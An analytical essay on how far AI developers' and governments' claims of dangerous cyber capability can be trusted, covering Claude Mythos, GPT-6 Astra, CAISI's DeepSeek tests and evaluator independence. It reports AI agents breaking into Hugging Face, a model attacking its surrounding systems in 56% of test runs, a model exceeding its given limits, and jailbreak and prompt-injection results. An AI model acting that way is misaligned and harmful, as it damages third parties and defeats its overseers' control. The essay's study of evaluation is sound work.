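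On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

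Keeping the model off the market cost Anthropic sales, but the arrangement introduced some of the world's largest technology companies to its best product. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Marcus adds that the company's valuation rose sharply after the announcement, although a model this good at programming might have raised it without any talk of danger.

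*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) sets out Anthropic's technical evidence. In one test, the models tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Outsiders couldn't check most of the other evidence, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify, and published a cryptographic hash for some of the hidden findings. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, which anyone can later use to check that the document hasn't been altered. They promised to release each document within 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A hash proves that Anthropic already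 had the document in April, but not that the flaw in it is serious.

### The sceptics' evidence

Within a day or so, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had turned off some of the protections a real attacker would face, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in an interview posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*.

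Marcus's first objection is partly fair, because a test without the usual protections shows less than a real attack would. Carlini and colleagues also reported a browser exploit that escaped two layers of protection, but they didn't name the browser, so readers couldn't verify the claim in April.

Mythos's improvement over Opus 4.6 looks larger on some tests than on others. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites a well-known benchmark on which Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%, and calls this solid incremental progress. Those scores also mean that Mythos failed about half as often. On the Firefox test, the two models' results differed by a factor of about 90. If the older model already does well on a benchmark, the newer one has little room to improve, but if the older model nearly always fails, any improvement can look enormous. Both kinds of test can be accurate,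 so someone who already had a view of Anthropic could cite whichever supported it.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, describes the experiment behind much of the argument about freely available models. His company, AISLE, runs its own system for finding software flaws and so competes with Anthropic's project. His team isolated the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had featured and gave it to eight small, cheap models with some background information. All eight found the flaw. An essay called *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that three prominent critics, Schneier, Marcus and Newport, all cited this work, so they were relying partly on one test by a competitor.

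The test had no control, so a model that called every function faulty would have passed. After Fort published it, a reader gave one of the models the corrected version of the function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort's team then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the corrected code in 12 of 18. At those rates, if one function in 100 has a serious flaw, only about 1.5% of the warnings would be real, though ordinary code would probably set off fewer false alarms than a newly repaired function.

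Fort added the new results to his article, which had already warned that his tests didn't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw without help. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he made a stronger argument that AISLE's full system had matched or beaten Mythos at finding unknown flaws in heavily tested software. The software's maintainers can check this claim about real discoveries. But AISLE's system uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show what the small models could do alone.

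### What outside testing confirmed

AISI ran Mythos on its simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the rise from three to six (p ≈ 0.37). But the newer version also completed an attack on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done.

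Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version of Mythos from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI's first result therefore seems to have understated what the partners were using. That result also helps explain why critics thought Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. The equal scores were evidence against Anthropic having something unique, but not against Mythos having the capability.

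AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems because its test networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the stronger version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in that skill.

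Much of the lead came from AISI's networks and three other benchmarks. Anthropic built one of the three and, according to its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), supported the development of the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. There is no sign that its support distorted either one, and OpenAI also uses ExploitBench. But helping to develop a benchmark gives a developer the kind of opportunity to influence a test that Esposito and Zhang's model describes, except that Anthropic might have welcomed a high score for danger. Epoch AI could recalculate the index without the three benchmarks to see how much of the lead remains.

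The evidence that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws is weaker than the evidence that it was much better at exploiting them. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations made public, and the number in May was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free searches for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget.

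The curl project offers a harder test because its code, which many programs use to transfer data, is among the most heavily audited. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by the project's lead maintainer, stresses that Mythos found only one. Epoch AI reports that the flaw was minor and came with four false alarms, and infers that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos could find. But a community effort then found 18 more flaws, four of them of medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Either the scan was too limited to find these flaws or Mythos wasn't good enough.

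Anthropic's count of serious flaws also shrank when people checked it. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that hired experts had reviewed 198 findings and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. They suggested that, at that rate, thousands more would prove to be high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were that serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of all 6,202 such findings would be that serious, which makes the model's count around 60% too high. The April sample may have been unrepresentative, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first. Anthropic published the lower figure itself, though a company trying to advertise its model would have had reason not to.

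Outside testing therefore supports much of the claim. Mythos was much better than earlier models at building exploits, and it found thousands of real flaws, though fewer serious ones than Anthropic first suggested. It is still uncertain whether it was also much better at finding flaws. The claim that releasing it would have been dangerous depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards that none of these tests included. Willison, an independent developer, thought in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the risk was credible and the extra time for defenders worth having. Anthropic didn't need to be sure of the danger to hold the model back, since caution can be sensible even when disaster is unlikely.

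Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. The release is consistent with both a real danger and a sales pitch, though Marcus took it as proof of a sales pitch, because Anthropic had written in April that it hoped to sell such models once it had better safeguards. The timing is more awkward for Anthropic, which wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and 18 days later considered its own good enough. It may have been close to finishing them in May. Outsiders could test whether they are good enough by measuring how much of the model's hacking ability a determined attacker can still use despite them.

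### When a declaration is expensive

A declaration of danger is believable if a company with a harmless model would lose by making it. Suppose declaring costs a company $10 million in delays and lost sales but brings in publicity worth $4 million. A company with a harmless model would lose $6 million by declaring. A company with a dangerous model would also avoid an expected loss of $8 million from misuse, so it would gain $2 million. Since only the second company gains by declaring, a declaration is evidence that the model is dangerous. If the publicity were worth $12 million, both companies would gain, and outsiders could not learn from a declaration whether the model is dangerous.

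OpenAI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra came with restrictions on its own work and product. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it placed Astra at Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, which is likely to bother customers who pay for a model to run long tasks unattended.

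OpenAI would presumably have delayed some of its training however it described Astra. It paused certain training for two weeks, and held back its larger runs for longer, because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, and doesn't say how much earlier it would otherwise have released it.

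The declaration also had promotional value. OpenAI opened its safety overview by calling Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and mentioned the Critical rating in the next sentence. After the July break-in, OpenAI had reason to look careful, and it would have been badly embarrassed if an outsider had discovered the danger first. Without figures for lost sales and the value of the publicity, nobody can say whether OpenAI gained or lost overall from the declaration.

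OpenAI's testing of Astra is better evidence of good faith. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a result alarming enough to publicize without further testing. But OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real.

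Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. This looks more costly than the Astra declaration, because it left OpenAI with no new product to sell and few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so the finding is harder to explain as advertising. But it concerns propensity, so it is weak evidence on whether developers exaggerate capabilities. A company can also blame safety for delaying a model that disappointed in other ways. If OpenAI later releases a similar model and publishes results from the same tests before and after its changes, outsiders can judge whether the stated reason was the real one.

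Even a ruinous cost would show only that a company believed its own warning. The estimate could still be wrong.

### The American government's tests of DeepSeek

A government may want a foreign model to look dangerous even though it sells no models itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to evaluate leading Chinese models, including for how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In the same plan, it sought to get other countries to adopt American AI. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. The administration, as the evaluators' principal, had therefore chosen both the target and some of the questions, and it could use an unfavourable result to promote American models.

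CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It reported that:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.
- When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%.
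- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim exaggerates a lead that was small on some benchmarks, and the second is a policy conclusion that no benchmark score can establish.

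DeepSeek's models were behind on hacking, the capability in the report closest to a direct threat, so the results don't show that they had unusually dangerous capabilities. They were weak at refusing criminals and resisting manipulation. Those are real risks to anyone who builds on the models, but a reader who heard only the word "dangerous" could easily have thought it referred to their capabilities. The factor of 12 is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 1% against 12% or 8% against 96%.

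The developer Eric Hartford called the report a political attack dressed up as science, and objected that it contained no evidence of spyware or hidden back doors. CAISI hadn't claimed to find any, so that objection applies more to Lutnick's statement than to CAISI's measurements. Critics also reasonably questioned the comparison, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and modify, while most of the American models tested were available only through their makers' services. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so a high refusal rate offers less protection in a downloadable model than in one that runs only on its maker's servers.

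The best defence of CAISI's jailbreak result is that others had found something similar. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and all of them worked. Cisco sells AI security products, so it may have welcomed finding a vulnerable model, but it had no instructions from the Commerce Department. In the same test, 96% of the prompts worked on a version of Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek's weakness seems to have been real, but the model's nationality is a poor explanation for it. CAISI's choice of American models for comparison could therefore have changed the message of its evaluation without changing any of DeepSeek's scores.

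The capability results could be biased in a different way, because a principal that wanted to show American superiority would gain if CAISI under-elicited the Chinese models. The simplest check is to compare CAISI's scores with the scores each developer published for the same models on the same benchmarks. If CAISI's scores were lower by a similar amount for every developer, its set-up was probably just less elaborate. A larger gap for DeepSeek than for the American developers would suggest bias, although DeepSeek might also have inflated its own scores.

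Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of analysing nuclear risk. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risk and leave society to decide how much to accept. By that standard, CAISI's evaluators could defend their numbers without defending Lutnick's conclusion, but releasing the two together makes it hard for readers to separate them. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of an arms race with China is helping push AI into American military systems under weaker safety standards. If they are right, declaring a foreign system dangerous may reduce scrutiny of domestic ones.

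### What real incidents can check

Incidents are a useful check on all these claims because the developer doesn't set the conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents could compromise a real company's systems, which AISI's tests on simulated networks could not show. It is evidence against the view that such warnings are pure marketing.

The incident didn't show that OpenAI had underrated its models, though. OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The next level, Critical, requires success against many well-protected systems, and the incident was a single break-in.

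OpenAI later built an imitation of the test to see how often its models would try something similar. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had used lessons from the July events to prepare Astra, so Astra's result on a test modelled on those events may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

The absence of an incident is much weaker evidence. Two months after the Mythos announcement, Marcus reminded readers that the world had not ended. But for most of that time only selected organisations had the model, and they were using it to fix flaws. Suppose that two months without a visible disaster were 99% likely if Anthropic had exaggerated and, because of those restrictions, 90% likely if it had told the truth. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that Anthropic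 told the truth only from 50% to about 48%. If anyone could have used the model freely, and two months without a visible disaster were therefore only 40% likely if Anthropic had told the truth, that probability should fall to about 29%.

GPT-5.5 is a slightly better test, because OpenAI released it with scores close to those of the early Mythos and no catastrophe followed. But it too came with safeguards against misuse, and attackers don't announce which tools they used, so a company whose network has been broken into may never learn whether an AI model helped.

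## What access, payment and law do to an evaluator's independence

In 2024 METR publicly denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described its early tests of both as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to report its findings outside the companies, though some people had assumed it would warn the public if it found anything alarming. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. METR couldn't train GPT-4 further to bring out its abilities, and it didn't have the version OpenAI released until after the launch.

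Under those terms, METR could be honest and still do little to correct a developer's bias, because the developer decided who learned the results. Evaluators have since won better terms, though these vary between companies and even between evaluators working with the same company.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Since October, six METR employees have had office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

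Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could therefore block a review of its own risk estimate. It has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, which gives SecureBio another reason not to annoy it. The need for approval doesn't always prevent publication, since SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report.

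OpenAI's terms were stricter in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

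The agreement that Apollo Research signed in November is better. Under its main terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

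Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

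Informal conversation with a company's employees can expose under-elicitation. An employee might mention that the company has a much better scaffold for its coding benchmarks than the one it used in the hacking test. An assessor who reads only the documents about the hacking test may never learn this.

Evaluators also need employees to feel safe talking to them. In October, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI fired them, and Balesni is a party to the dispute. But employees who believed that talking to evaluators was dangerous would tell them less, even if that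 belief were false.

### A report without most of its evidence

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

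METR had also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is rare and valuable evidence, because an outside evaluator checked a developer's published account against the developer's own data. Anthropic let METR publish the criticism, so METR had real control over its conclusions.

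The redactions matter because the estimate is close to Anthropic's threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. METR's range includes values above and below a doubling, and its baseline period differs from the 2018–2024 one in Anthropic's policy. Readers without the evidence can't easily tell whether Cotra is right.

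Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risk. He added that the project predates the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it, so the October terms may lead to fewer redactions.

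His reasons may be sincere, but they would bias public estimates downward even if nobody at Anthropic wanted that. The best evidence that a model is very capable is often also the most useful to a competitor or an attacker, so if a company removes sensitive evidence, even by a neutral rule, the evidence that remains will tend to be less alarming than the whole.

### Donations, free tokens and contracts

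METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies, and promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it can't remove. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, and they also gave it free computing in its early days.

Free tokens can be worth a lot. An evaluator that runs 100 tasks five times each, with 50 million tokens per run, uses 25 billion tokens. At the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview's partners, that would cost $625,000 if every token were input and about $3.1 million if every token were output. A nonprofit that had to pay might give the model fewer tokens and get lower scores. Free tokens reduce this under-elicitation, but they also make the evaluator more dependent on the company.

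METR depends on companies for access as well. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels past assessments by whether the developer took part, and lists METR's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The three assessments without a company's involvement, all from the first half of 2025, were of Chinese models that anyone could download.

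Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. A field that relies on donors may stay too small to test every important model, and a fee doesn't have to depend on the findings. But even with a fixed fee, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient if the client decides whether to hire them again.

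Other business between the two parties can matter more than the fee. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company and no payment that depends on what they find. Accenture does not meet the first condition at Anthropic because the two companies have a joint business group. A possible acquisition is another kind of tie. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A future offer of that size would be far larger than any fee, though turning one down is also some evidence of independence.

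Disclosure helps only if it comes in time. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. The funding became public that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, up from about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI later admitted it should have been more open and explained that its contract had restricted disclosure until around the time of o3's launch.

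Epoch AI then tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the solutions, because the released model was different, OpenAI may have used more compute in its own test, and the problem set had changed. OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, but the same contract terms on a test of dangerous capabilities would leave readers just as unable to account for the sponsor's interest.

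Donors can have an agenda too. Leicht complains that the same funders support evaluators and campaigns for mandatory evaluation. METR's list of supporters partly supports this, since it includes Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund policy work on AI. But the list also includes the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI, so METR doesn't depend on funders with a single outlook. The shared funders have more reason to welcome the conclusion that more testing is needed than any particular score. That conclusion could follow from an alarming or inconclusive result, but not from a convincing rule-out claim.

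### Changing who pays and who chooses

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo and the AI Underwriting Company, organisations that could gain from a larger auditing market, which is a reason to examine each proposal closely. Most of the proposals have drawbacks, which it acknowledges.

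A common fund is the simplest alternative. Every large developer would pay a levy, and the fund would hire the evaluators, so no developer could reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. The evaluators would have to please whoever runs the fund, though, and they might exaggerate dangers to justify a larger levy. Nobody has tried this for frontier AI. The best evidence comes from the Gujarat pollution trial, which tested central payment only in combination with other changes.

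An insurer has a reason to dislike low risk estimates, but only for the losses it covers. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion and the policy pays at most $1 billion. If an assessment understates the yearly probability by one percentage point, the insurer undercharges by $10 million a year. The other $490 million in expected yearly losses falls on people who are not party to the contract. An insurer might also welcome an overestimate because it justifies a higher premium, unless a competitor offers a lower one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments settle what insurance covers and require their suppliers to carry explicit AI cover. Insurance could then work reasonably well for ordinary accidents, but it would work least well for the largest ones.

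If a regulator assigned the evaluator, developers could no longer shop for a favourable one. This remedy addresses the present arrangement most directly, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. But the regulator would still have its own interests, and the American government's tests of DeepSeek show why those matter. Evaluators who wanted more assignments would have to please the regulator instead of the developer.

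Government testers can already work without a developer's fee. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. CAISI kept working and combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. A contractor with a fixed fee might have stopped earlier. But OpenAI chose to publish this example, and it concerned the security of a product rather than a dangerous capability. The agreement was also voluntary.

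Rotation limits how much future business an evaluator can protect by being lenient. Suppose a strict evaluator has a 70% chance of keeping the contract each year and a lenient one has a 90% chance. With no time limit, the strict evaluator can expect about 3.3 years of work and the lenient one 10, so leniency is worth 6.7 years of fees. With a three-year limit, they can expect 2.19 and 2.71 years, so leniency is worth only about half a year of fees. If the developer had to guarantee all three years at the start, being lenient would not earn the evaluator any extra years.

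Rotation also loses evaluators' knowledge of a developer's systems, which Charnock and colleagues argue can help them respond faster to an incident. A developer could keep the same evaluation organisation and rotate the individuals, which would weaken personal loyalties, but the organisation would still have an interest in having its contract renewed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. These periods give evaluators less reason to please a possible employer, and they keep recent employees from judging their former colleagues' work. But they don't remove friendships, and they shrink an already small group of experts. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and founded METR that year, partly because she wanted a neutral body to do evaluations.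 A one-year rule would have kept her from testing GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. She had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so a former employee's bias doesn't necessarily favour the company.

### Protecting the work and the report

When an evaluator has editorial control, the developer can't suppress its conclusions, but can still choose the scope of the evaluation, withhold evidence and decide whether to invite the evaluator back. Charnock and colleagues propose detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact, and want evaluators to say whether a redaction was material to their conclusions. METR's November report is the best test of editorial control in AI so far. METR published a conclusion that criticised Anthropic, but readers had to take much of it on trust.

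A safe harbour, a legal protection for research done in good faith, would let evaluators probe models without fear of being sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making it conditional on good practice, so that careless evaluators would remain liable. Developers could still limit evaluators' access under such a law. No AI experiment has compared evaluators with and without this protection.

The law can also make developers less open. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may fear what embedded assessors will uncover, and that courts may compel disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has new agreements with assessors, and that California sued it in November over what the attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company being sued over such incidents has reason to limit what assessors write down,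 whatever it thinks of their work.

Registering methods in advance, as researchers did for the laboratory trial with 153 novices, makes later changes harder to hide, but an evaluator can still register a weak test. Similarly, Apollo's agreement names four claims that Apollo will check, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Readers will notice if one of these goes unanswered, but they won't learn whether the claims hold for models or periods that OpenAI left out of the agreement.

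The last remedy is to give two opposing teams the same model and budget. One team would earn a bonus for every dangerous capability it demonstrated, and the other for every flaw it found in those demonstrations, such as leaked answers or a tester's hint. Each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. However, neither would be paid to show that a capability is absent, so both could still miss a dangerous one. Readers would also need to see both reports together, since either alone would be as one-sided as Team B's.

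In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something related when they ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. A competitor has a motive to find faults, but it may also go easy on a company that is testing the competitor's models in return. The tests covered topics such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and scheming, but the two companies weren't contesting whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Opposing teams therefore remain untested for the estimates that matter most here.

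Closer inspection has drawbacks under all of these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues concede that embedded assessments take up staff time, may displace other work and increase the risk that trade secrets leak. They suggest supervising the evaluators and keeping them away from unrelated operations, but a company that supervises evaluators can also see what they are looking for. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise and that a finding can go out of date within days or weeks. It also says that the two highest of its four levels of assurance aren't feasible yet. Those include the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, so for now even a very good audit partly relies on the company's honesty.

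### What binds developers in December 2026

| Arrangement | Force | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary code for meeting it | The developer, but the European Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer, or the Commission for its own tests |
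| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer | Left open |
| Anthropic's pledge | Voluntary, with agreed terms | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR takes no fee |
| OpenAI's pledge | Voluntary, with signed agreements | OpenAI | METR takes no fee |

The yearly audit in Illinois will check whether large developers comply with the law, which requires them to publish safety frameworks. Each framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor may be able to confirm compliance without repeating any capability tests. The law should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company can still choose an easy threshold and a friendly auditor.

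Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise that qualified, independent outsiders will evaluate their most capable models. The Code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already known to be safe enough, and for a company that can't find qualified evaluators after an early search. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could try to use either exception. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Of the arrangements in the table, this is the only one that lets somebody other than the developer choose the evaluator. METR has a small contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on assessing loss of control, so European regulators already pay at least one evaluator.

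Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed other designs, but neither had become law by the end of that year. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and from whom, so certifiers would have had a reason to compete by being lenient, though the risk of losing their licences would have limited this. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that accepted complaints about them. That would have given auditors a reputation to protect, but the company being audited would still have chosen its auditor and normally paid for the audit.

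The White House accord of September commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't define independence, and nobody can enforce the accord. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but notes that the announcement didn't mention the stronger promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still fulfil that promise.

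Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. He is right about the difference in power, but Anthropic's reputation would suffer somewhat if it ended METR's access after a critical report, and that risk is METR's main protection for now.

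## Where the comparison with intelligence assessment holds and where it fails

Intelligence analysts and AI evaluators both have to tell powerful people how dangerous something is before anyone can be sure, so several writers on AI have looked for lessons in the Cold War and Iraq. Most of those lessons are about policy or rival states, and few are about capability tests. An analyst rarely gets to see the foreign weapon being assessed, whereas an evaluator can usually run the AI system and often works for the company that built it.

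### Who draws the comparison and what they conclude

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Shlegeris, 2025) attributes the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction to confirmation bias, political pressure to support the invasion, and perhaps overcorrection after the agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991. People outside the government then deferred to officials whose evidence was largely secret. Shlegeris, who says he is no expert on the war, is more interested in how the war came about. Before the September 11 attacks, the officials who wanted to remove Saddam Hussein were one faction among several. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they roughly fitted that faction's worldview and made the faction dominant. He thinks an AI disaster could likewise empower people whose worries only loosely match what happened, and that they might respond badly.

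This argument is about policy after a shock, but it implies that capability estimates will rise after an alarming incident, even for systems that haven't changed. Researchers could test this by comparing what evaluators wrote about the same model before and after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some increase would be justified, because the break-in was new evidence of what such models can do. A commenter objected that Shlegeris had left out oil as a motive for the war. If the administration had other motives, a more accurate estimate might not have prevented the war.

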